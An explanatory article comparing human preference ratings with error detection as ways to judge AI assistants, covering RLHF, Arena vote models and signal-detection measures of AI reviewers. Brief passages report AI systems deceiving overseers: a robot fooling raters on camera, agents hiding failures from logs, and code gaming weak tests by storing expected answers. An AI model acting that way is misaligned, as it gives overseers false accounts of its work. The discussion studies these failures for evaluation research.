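# When human preference ratings and error detection disagree about which AI assistant is better

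## Two ways to judge an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained to carry out requests in ordinary language, such as summarising an article, writing a program or explaining a rash. Developers need to know whether a new version is better than the last, and people choosing an assistant need to know which one suits their purpose. One common way to compare two assistants is to show people responses from both and ask which they prefer. Another is to count errors, either those each assistant makes or those it catches in someone else's work. The two methods can rank the same assistants in opposite orders.

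*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives a small example of how preference ratings and error detection can disagree. The paper introduces CriticGPT, a model built at OpenAI that writes critiques, which are lists of claimed problems in an answer, in this case a computer program. In the example, a program with a serious bug receives two critiques. One describes the bug correctly but also makes a false claim. The other misses the bug and raises two minor points, both correct. Which critique is better?

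Which critique is better depends on what one counts. Suppose the program has exactly three real problems, the serious bug and the two small ones. The quibbling critique finds two of them and raises no false alarm (a reported problem that does not exist). The critique that reports the serious bug finds only that one and raises one false alarm, so it does worse on both counts. But a programmer who relies on the quibbling critique ships the serious bug, while one who relies on the other critique fixes it and wastes a few minutes on the false alarm. If we judge only by whether a critique finds the serious bug, the second critique is better. If we simply ask readers which critique they prefer, the answer depends on how much a false claim annoys them, whether they can tell that it is false, and perhaps which critique is shorter or better written.

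In a real example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder named "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder named "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this flaw but also overstated the severity of several other issues in the same code.

The researchers asked the contractors who compared critiques several questions instead of relying on one. Contractors rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a critique pointed out a particular bug the researchers already knew about, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall relative to the others. They agreed with one another more about the known bug than about nitpicks, fake problems or completeness. On ordinary code answers, with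 no known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

The answer to the overall question is a preference rating, which is a person's judgement of which of two or more responses is better, or their score for a response's overall quality. The question about the known bug measures error detection, which means finding real problems.

### Errors caught and errors made

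"Error detection" can refer to two different situations. In critiques and code review, the assistant looks for errors in a text or program, and its score depends on how many of the real errors it reports and how many of its reports are correct. In summaries and medical answers, a person, a program or another model checks what the assistant wrote for mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a fact that the original article does not contain, and the score counts those mistakes. Skill at finding errors does not guarantee skill at avoiding them, or vice versa, so "assistant A does better on errors" means little unless it is clear which situation is meant.

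Preference can differ from accuracy in both cases. For the assistant as reviewer, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared a human annotator with an AI annotator. Each marked wording that demeans disabled people, explained the problem and suggested a correction. Judging sentence by sentence, participants agreed with the two annotators about equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. When asked which annotator they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human and the rest had no preference. The study attributes the difference in preference to style and structure. Because it measured accuracy by the participants' agreement, it cannot rule out that one annotator was right more often in ways they overlooked. Still, the preference figures alone would suggest that the AI was clearly the better annotator, and the participants' sentence-level judgements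 do not support that.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request lowered it much less. An assistant with a few more factual errors and a few fewer refusals could therefore easily have scored higher overall.

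### How ratings become a training signal

Preference ratings matter more because developers use them to train new assistants as well as to compare finished ones. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which was used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples, and then takes four steps.

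1. The developers sample responses. The model writes several different answers to the same request, between four and nine in this case.
2. Paid raters compare the answers and rank them from best to worst. Every ranking yields many pairs: four answers give 6, and nine give 36. InstructGPT's rankings covered about 33,000 requests.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a second language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number for a request and a response. Training adjusts it until the answer that raters preferred tends to get the higher number. (The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, comes in the next section.)
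4. The developers optimise the assistant against the reward model. The assistant answers a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds the assistant close to its starting point.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, based only on what it learned from their choices. If raters consistently favour long answers, the reward model can learn to score length, and the assistant can learn to produce it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward as at best a proxy for what the developers want, which is why the last step includes the penalty. Lambert also notes that raters choose the better of the answers offered, which is often not a correct one, since all of them may be wrong.

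Training on preferences does not necessarily make an assistant less accurate. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the material in the request, InstructGPT models also made things up about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of responses compared with 41%.

A verifiable reward needs no raters and, in most set-ups, no reward model. A program checks the answer, and the result is the reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In another, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each number in that series is the sum of the two before it). The checker runs the function on three inputs with known results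 and gives a reward of 1 only if all three outputs are correct.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and that developers can work out what they are pushing the model towards. But the task must be one that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness.

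A check can also be too weak for its own task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the case of a program that exploits gaps in the tests. In the Fibonacci example, a function that merely stored the three expected results would pass and earn full reward. The tests also miss a drawback in the genuine solution that Lambert prints. It recomputes the same values so many times that finding the fiftieth number takes tens of billions of steps. A programmer would rightly prefer a version that finishes at once.

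### What each signal leaves out

Raters can reward only what they notice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object without grasping it. On screen this looked like a successful grasp, so the raters rewarded it. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

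*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same problem mathematically, for an AI agent that runs commands on a user's computer while the rater sees only a log file. If the agent can keep failures out of the log, training may favour hiding them, because the rater then overestimates how well the work went. If the rater is too sceptical of a log with little detail, training may instead favour adding detail the rater doesn't want, so that the rater doesn't underestimate the work. These are deliberately simple worked examples, not observations of real assistants, but they show that both problems can arise even with careful raters, simply because part of the work is hidden from them.

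With text, everything is on the page, but checking it takes knowledge and time. To test one way raters go wrong, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark the errors, and then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. The researchers concede that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The crowdworkers were asked to find errors rather than say what they liked, so a confident tone can distort human error counts as well as preference ratings.

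Confidence is one of several surface features, such as length, formatting, fluency and tone, that are distinct from whether the content is right. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that ratings also favour longer responses and responses that agree with the user. The problem may grow as assistants improve. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's paper on CriticGPT, observes that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate, so raters find them harder to spot. The paper calls this "a fundamental limitation of RLHF".

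Preference ratings remain useful even when a more accurate measure of correctness is available, because some requests have no correct answer and some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Lambert, for example, prints two assistants' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, which no checker could settle. In OpenAI's early work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly, but the resulting backflip was noticeably less elegant.

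Even where facts matter, a correct answer can be a poor one. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters that a helpful response uses clear language, answers the question the person meant to ask even if they put it badly, and does not ramble or repeat the question back. A response can fail on all of these without containing a false statement. The reader then has to spend more time and effort on it, which an error count does not measure.

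Error counts are also biased, because an assistant can lower its count by saying less. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to be cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% of responses to 24%. In the remaining responses, the researchers' own check found fewer factual errors than usual, apparently because the answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The cautious models look like an improvement if judged on factual errors alone, but people gave their answers the lowest quality scores in the experiment.

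How much a preference rating reflects accuracy also depends on what raters are told to value. For InstructGPT's final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. Raters could prefer a less truthful response only if the difference in truthfulness was slight, the response was much more helpful, and it did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. When collecting the ratings used to train the model, the same team had told raters to put helpfulness first.

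## How to collect preference ratings and find what they reward

The result of a preference test depends on who the raters are, what they see and which question they answer. Two large collections of ratings differ on all three. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two AI models side by side and votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 128,317 English-language Arena votes to estimate what voters reward. PRISM is a research data set from late 2023 in which crowdworkers scored each answer separately. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares those scores with what the same people said they valued.

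### Choosing raters and asking the question

Arena users write their own requests and voting is optional, so a win rate there reflects the preferences of Arena users who choose to vote. Of the requests that Fradkin and colleagues could classify, 38% were for information, 19% for writing, 16% for practical guidance and 13% for code. PRISM's organisers instead recruited for variety, and the 1,396 participants in the analysis live in 35 countries.

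People who ask their own questions know what they wanted, but they often can't tell whether the answer is right. Specialists can check more of an answer, but their tastes may differ from those of the people who will use the assistant. For example, this is a reason to report clinicians' preferences separately from patients'.

Raters should not know which assistant wrote which answer, because a famous name may sway them. Arena picks the two models at random and hides their names until after the vote. The order of the answers should be random too, in case raters favour one side of the screen. Position has little effect on Arena, where Fradkin and colleagues estimate that appearing on the right raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%.

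Raters can compare answers directly or score each one separately. Comparisons are less affected by how strict raters are, because a strict rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner. Separate scores show how big the difference is and whether any of the answers was good. PRISM's participants scored up to four answers to the same request from 1 to 100, and the gap between their highest and lowest scores was typically 52 points. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares answers only within a conversation, so a model gains no advantage from being scored by a generous rater.

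Instructions can tell raters what to value, as InstructGPT's did, but they can also change how carefully people read. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment with 419 people, some of whom were warned that language models can make things up. The warned participants rated texts with minor or major fabrications as less accurate than unwarned participants did, but they did not rate genuine texts significantly lower. So the warning helped people tell true from false instead of making them suspicious of everything. It also led to more "dislikes" but had little effect on "likes" or "shares".

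Even a careful rater needs time and some way to check an answer's claims. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the information made people more sceptical. A rater with thirty seconds per answer and no search engine can judge little beyond how the answer reads, so anyone who publishes a preference test should state how long raters had and whether they could look things up.

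### Paying for accuracy

Raters usually earn the same whether their judgements are right or wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested what happens when mistakes cost money. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

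In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. A later experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without the AI, participants answered 28% of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 30. With it, they answered 10% correctly and reported an average confidence of 76.

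Other participants in that later experiment earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among those with access to the AI, payment reduced how often people consulted it, from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9, and raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. Yet they still declined only 2% of the questions. They got about 81% of the questions wrong, which works out to an average loss of nearly 40 cents over the six questions, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining them all.

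Marcoccia and colleagues then reminded people of the payment rule at every question. Payment now raised the share of questions that people with AI access declined from 2% to 8%, but paid participants without the AI declined 41%. When the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, the pattern was much the same, and payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

These people were answering questions rather than rating assistants, and the answers they saw were almost always wrong, unlike a good assistant's. But raters also have to decide whether they know enough to judge, and the results suggest they would rarely use an "I can't tell" button once they had a fluent answer in front of them. Paying raters for correct judgements on test items with known answers would probably help somewhat.

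### Ties and "both bad"

An Arena voter can choose either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Ties make up 17% of votes and "both bad" another 15%, so almost a third have no winner. Leaving out ties exaggerates the difference between assistants. Suppose assistant A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, assistant B wins 30 and the other 30 are ties. A's win rate is 57% without the ties, but 55% if each tie counts as half a win for both.

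Fradkin and colleagues treat a "both bad" vote as a separate outcome from a tie because it carries information that a tie does not. A high share of "both bad" votes can suggest that an assistant wins often only because its rivals are terrible, which the win rate alone can't show.

### From votes to strength scores

With many assistants, raw win rates can mislead, because an assistant that happened to meet weak opponents looks strong. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each assistant one strength score, s. The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

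`P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))`

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 0.39 gives 1 / (1 + 0.677), or about 60%. The scores are measured in logits. A computer finds them by adjusting them until the votes people cast are as probable as possible under the formula.

Elo scores are the same scores on a different scale. One logit is about 174 Elo points, so a gap of 0.39 logits is about 68 points. A gap of 100 points means the higher-scoring assistant has a 64% win rate.

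The model assumes that a single ranking explains everyone's choices. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If raters prefer C to A instead, no set of scores fits all three results. A single score can also hide disagreement. An assistant that half the raters love and half dislike may get the same score as one that everyone finds acceptable.

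Small gaps take many votes to establish. With no ties, an observed win rate of 52% needs about 2,400 votes before its 95% margin of error excludes 50%. Those votes should cover many different requests, because a model's answer to the same request changes each time. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 requests five times each. They estimated that the appeal of a model's answers varied about as much from one attempt to the next as it did from the model's particular strengths and weaknesses on different requests. So a single answer is a poor guide to which model handles a given request better.

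### Asking people what they value

A win rate doesn't show why people chose as they did. The obvious way to find out is to ask them. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities of an AI response were to them. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89 and fluency 87. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, the lowest of the seven qualities analyzed.

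*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared these stated priorities with 29,347 scored answers. For each quality, the researchers devised a rough measure that a computer could calculate from an answer's text. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not give higher scores to answers that did better on its measure. They did, however, favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal wording, were at least as closely associated with scores as the measures of the seven stated qualities.

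The mismatch may come from the measure rather than from people ignoring facts they claim to care about, because a measure calculated from an answer's wording is a poor test of whether its claims are true. Still, a survey in which everyone rates accuracy highly is no evidence that their ratings will favor the more accurate assistant.

Specific comments were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight when scoring, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation. So asking "Was this answer too long?" is probably more useful than asking "How much do you value concise answers?"

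### Separating accuracy from surface features

Researchers can also work out what people reward from the votes themselves. Fradkin and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula by scoring each answer instead of each assistant. An answer's score is a sum of several parts:

- the value of its surface features, thirteen in all, including length, lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, tone and hedging;
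- minus a cost for inaccuracy;
- plus an amount for the model that wrote it, which covers whatever makes that model's answers popular beyond the other parts;
- plus the small advantage of appearing on the right.

The same formula as before converts the difference between two such sums into a win rate. The weights can vary by user and by request.

The inaccuracy measure comes from a language model called GLM 5.2, which scored every answer from 0 to 10 and was told to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. One answer that got a 5 said that China's college entrance exam usually falls on the last weekend of June, then correctly gave June 7 and 8 as the dates for two years.

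The researchers fitted the weights on 115,396 votes and kept another 12,921 to test the model's predictions. Accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices, but mostly because people avoid bad errors. When two answers differ only in accuracy, a user with average tastes prefers one scored 7 to one scored 3 in 73% of cases, and almost never picks one scored 0. But the same user prefers a perfect answer to one scored 7 only 57% of the time.

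By comparison, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. One standard deviation longer means roughly three times as long, since the study measures length on a logarithmic scale and the middle 80% of answers run from 81 to 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### When the longer answer beats the more accurate one

Together, these estimates predict how often a user will prefer a longer answer to a more accurate one. Suppose one answer is perfect and the other scores 7 for accuracy but is one standard deviation longer. The extra length adds 0.39 logits and the lower accuracy subtracts 0.29, so the longer answer leads by 0.10 logits and wins about 52% of the time. If it scores 4 instead, the accuracy penalty rises to 0.76 logits, and it wins only about 41% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, always for a user with average tastes and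 an average request.

| Accuracy score of the flawed answer | Cost of inaccuracy (logits) | Win rate against a perfect answer of the same length | Win rate if the flawed answer is one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% | 52% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 32% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% | 8% |

Extra length can thus outweigh a minor error but not a serious one. This preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more of what voters need. The accuracy score is designed to exclude helpfulness, so a correct one-line answer and a correct full explanation can both get a 10. Length was not varied at random in these data, so a cleaner test would compare an answer with a padded version that adds words but no information.

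### Who cares about accuracy, and when

Users differ widely in how much weight they give judged accuracy. In the main version of the model, 16% give it none, and for them the longer answer in the example wins 60% of the time no matter how inaccurate it is. A user at the 75th percentile weighs accuracy 1.6 times as heavily as the average user does, and for that user the longer answer wins only about 48% of the time when it is scored 7.

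The 16% figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits the votes equally well, with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. A version that sorts users into three groups predicts the held-out votes slightly better. In that version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If that version is right, a minority of users accounts for most of the total weight on accuracy. The model also treats each vote as coming from a new person, so some of the apparent differences between users may be changes in one person's mood or purpose between votes.

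People are also more forgiving of errors on requests where they tend to choose long, heavily formatted answers. A shift of one standard deviation in that direction reduces the penalty for inaccuracy by 42%, and the perfect answer then beats the answer scored 7 only 54% of the time.

Users' formatting preferences often cancel out when averaged. For the average user, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without one. Users are almost evenly split on emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers.

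Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate a service that knows each user's tastes. For every request, it picked whichever of ten models' answers the user would probably like best. Its picks beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user, 65% of the time. But the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of seven benchmarks, against 70 for Gemini. In a second simulation, Gemini received instructions describing each user's tastes, and its answers won 68% of the time. Nearly all of that gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, while changes in accuracy contributed little. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain, and the preference model's score rises with a link whether or not the link works. Both win rates are predictions from the model, not new human votes, but they show how a service could become more popular without becoming more accurate.

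### Confidence, and errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more factual errors when an answer sounds confident, so confidence is harder to separate from accuracy than length is. In the Arena votes, however, assertive wording lowers an answer's chance of winning by 0.05 logits on average, and tentative wording lowers it by 0.10 logits, to between 47% and 48%.

The two findings are compatible. Voters may overlook more errors in confident answers even if they don't like a confident tone for its own sake. The Arena model would not detect this, because it adds up the effects of tone and accuracy separately, as if an error hurt a confident answer as much as a hesitant one. Researchers could test for it by letting the effect of inaccuracy depend on tone. Better still, they could show raters confident and cautious versions of the same false claim.

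### When a model judges accuracy

All of these estimates rely on GLM 5.2's accuracy scores. To check those scores, Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the answers in 1,400 of the comparisons. When they grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10), the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of answers. They agreed on most of the high scores, but Claude gave a middle score to only 46% of the answers that GLM had placed in the middle group. The models disagreed 27% of the time on comparisons with very long requests or answers, and 17% of the time on the rest.

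A 7 and a 10 fall in the same group, so the 81% figure doesn't test the distinction between them, which the 57% result depends on. If some of the answers scored 7 were flawless, voters had no reason to prefer the 10s to them, and the estimate understates how much people care about small errors. The estimate can also overstate how much people reward accuracy, because when GLM and the voters miss the same plausible mistake, the answer gets both a high accuracy score and the vote.

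The simple counts have the same weakness. When two answers had different accuracy scores, the higher-scored one won 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. It won 64% of the time when the scores fell in different groups. Some of the remaining votes went to the less accurate answer, and in others GLM had given the less accurate answer the higher score. Claude's scores can't separate these cases, because the two language models may make the same mistakes.

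## How to measure error detection

Researchers can measure error detection by asking an assistant to review material in which they already know some of the errors, then comparing its reports with an answer key of those errors. This is a stronger test than a language model's accuracy scores. The same methods work for a human or machine checker that looks for mistakes in an assistant's own output.

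### Where the known errors come from

The quickest way to get an answer key is to plant the errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this with 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The AI reviewers read a clean copy of each paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy generally had four planted errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in the citations and one of a general kind. Across the three altered copies, each kind of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant one. The researchers therefore knew which errors they had planted and how obvious each one was, and they could measure false alarms from complaints about the clean copy.

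But planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review short hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For 42 of the designs, the test included both a real bug, left by a language model that tried to write the design, and a planted one, made by a single change such as a swapped operator. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted bug 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a planted change is visible in one spot, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

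*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a wider gap. It tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers with low confidence scores. The system withheld between 70% and 100% of planted errors, depending on their kind, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the underlying model itself produced. Even the figures for planted errors overstate how well the system detects them, because it had already withheld over a third of the same answers before errors were planted in them.

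Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. For CriticGPT, contractors tried to plant bugs that a critic model would miss. McAleese and colleagues found that these bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than the bugs raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

Errors that people caught earlier are natural, but they include only errors a person can catch. An answer key made from them favors human reviewers and gives no credit for finding a problem that everyone missed. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) used human reviewers' comments on instruction files for coding agents as its answer key. Two AI reviewers, OpenCode and Claude, found only 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems in it. These percentages don't show whether the AI reviewers' other complaints were right.

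For code, a failing test can serve as the key. Mahmud's benchmark pairs a correct version of each design that passes a simulation with a buggy version that fails it. A test gives a clear result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it covers only what somebody thought to test, as the Fibonacci example showed, and it can also require something that wasn't part of the task.

Researchers rely on experts to judge translations, advice and other work that no test can check. In Lan, Zhang and colleagues' *CRITICEVAL*, GPT-4 drafted critiques of answers to nine kinds of task, including translation, summarising and general chat, and human experts corrected the drafts to produce reference critiques. GPT-4 then graded other models' critiques from 1 to 10 against these references. Each reference counted as an 8, so a better critique could score higher. Expert references cover far more kinds of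 fault than a test, but they include only the faults the experts thought of. Experts who correct a model's draft may also notice fewer faults than if they had written the critique from scratch.

The last option is to wait and see which errors turn out to matter. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 open-source software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They had AI agents search the old versions for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the collected bugs, and in every run at most 8.1% of the reports matched one. This answer key shows what maintainers thought worth fixing, but it omits every bug they had not yet reached. *PROBE* estimates that even if an agent reported exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the key.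 Public fixes may also be in a model's training data, although the researchers found no sign of this in the models they could check.

Incidents after release, such as an outage or an injured patient, are the strongest evidence that an error was serious. But they are rare and slow to appear, and they reveal only the errors that someone traced.

### Recall, precision and severity

Recall is the share of real problems that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its reported problems that are real. The opening example has one serious bug and two small ones. The critique that reports only the small bugs has a recall of 67% and a precision of 100%. The critique that reports the serious bug has a recall of 33% and a precision of 50%.

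Weighting errors by severity can reverse the ranking. If the serious bug counts as ten points and each small one as one point, the quibbling critique scores 2 of 12 points, or 17%, and the other scores 10 of 12, or 83%. The weights are a judgement about how much harm errors do, so researchers should set them before they see any results.

The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free items that a reviewer flags, so the test must include some error-free items to measure it. The rate is simple to calculate when the reviewer passes or rejects whole programs, but a long report has no obvious number of error-free passages to divide by. For reports, the number of complaints per error-free copy is a workable substitute, provided that someone checks that those copies really contain no errors.

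An agent can raise its recall by reporting more bugs, because recall doesn't penalize wrong reports. In Paina and colleagues' study, the number of bugs an agent reported was strongly correlated with its recall (0.94). Muse Spark 1.3 had slightly higher recall than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 15.9% against 15.2%, but it made 8,372 reports to DeepSeek's 5,019, and its precision was 4.8% against DeepSeek's 8.1%. Someone who saw only the recall figures would choose Muse Spark and have 3,353 more reports to read for a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

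Reporting more errors doesn't always produce a better score. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) had AI agents look for planted defects in apps. The model Opus made 383 reports in a simple set-up and 237 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the shorter list had higher recall and precision.

Many benchmarks combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Benchmarks can also measure what a busy reader would see. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports how often the first finding names the known vulnerability and how many findings a developer must read per task.

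### Separating skill from willingness to flag

Suppose assistant A flags 80% of faulty items and 40% of sound ones, while assistant B flags 60% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones. A has higher recall, but recall alone doesn't show whether A is better at telling faulty items from sound ones or just flags items more readily.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, can answer this. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold. Skill is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). Willingness to flag is the position of the threshold, called the criterion and written c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026),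 which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

`d′ = z(H) − z(FA)`

`c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))`

H is the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, FA is the share of sound items it flags, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, so its d′ is 1.1. For B, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so its d′ is 1.5, which makes B the more skilled reviewer. A negative criterion means the reviewer flags readily. A has higher recall because its criterion is lower, at −0.29 against 0.51 for B.

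The theory also predicts that if B flagged as readily as A, with a false-alarm rate of 40% and its d′ unchanged, it would catch 90% of faulty items. The last two rows of the table assume that 10 items in 100 are faulty.

| | A | B | B with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged (recall) | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Sound items flagged (false-alarm rate) | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| d′ (skill) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
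| c (criterion) | −0.29 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Precision | 18% | 40% | 20% |
| Cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1 | 76 | 89 | 56 |

Precision depends on how common faults are. If half of all items were faulty instead of a tenth, A's precision would be 67% and B's 86%, even though neither assistant had changed. Precision and F1 scores therefore cannot be compared between benchmarks with different shares of faulty items.

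Greater skill doesn't settle which assistant to use. In the table, B misses four faults to A's two, so if B's threshold is fixed, A is the cheaper choice whenever a miss costs more than 13.5 times as much as a false alarm. If B's threshold can move, B is better at these costs too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the rule for the best threshold. In simplified form, a reviewer should flag an item when

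`P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound) > (P(sound) / P(faulty)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)`

If one item in ten is faulty and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The reviewer should then flag an item even when the evidence is twice as likely to come from a sound item as from a faulty one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 9, and the reviewer should flag an item only when the evidence is more than 9 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one.

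Real reviewers can differ in this way. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 had slightly higher recall than Claude Haiku 5.5, catching 98.2% of buggy designs compared with 96.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected only 1.8%. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Haiku.

The formula for d′ breaks down when a reviewer flags all or none of a group, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add half an item to each count of flagged items and one to each group's total. With this fix, a reviewer that flags 10 of 10 faulty items and 1 of 10 sound ones gets a d′ of 2.8, but the same percentages on 100 items of each kind give 3.8. We therefore learn little from a high d′ on a small test.

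The formula also assumes that the evidence varies as much among faulty items as among sound ones. Researchers can avoid that assumption if the reviewer gives a confidence rating with each verdict. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes how to treat each level of confidence as a separate threshold and plot recall against the false-alarm rate at each one. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one.

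### What counts as a catch

A reviewer can reject a faulty item for a reason unrelated to the fault, and one that rejects nearly everything will often do so. In one case from Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design whose reset was wrong, but they identified a piece of legal code as the error and didn't mention the reset.

Mahmud therefore checked the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% identified the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained the defect in only 41% of all buggy designs. For another third, its explanation would have sent an engineer to the wrong place or been too vague to locate the bug.

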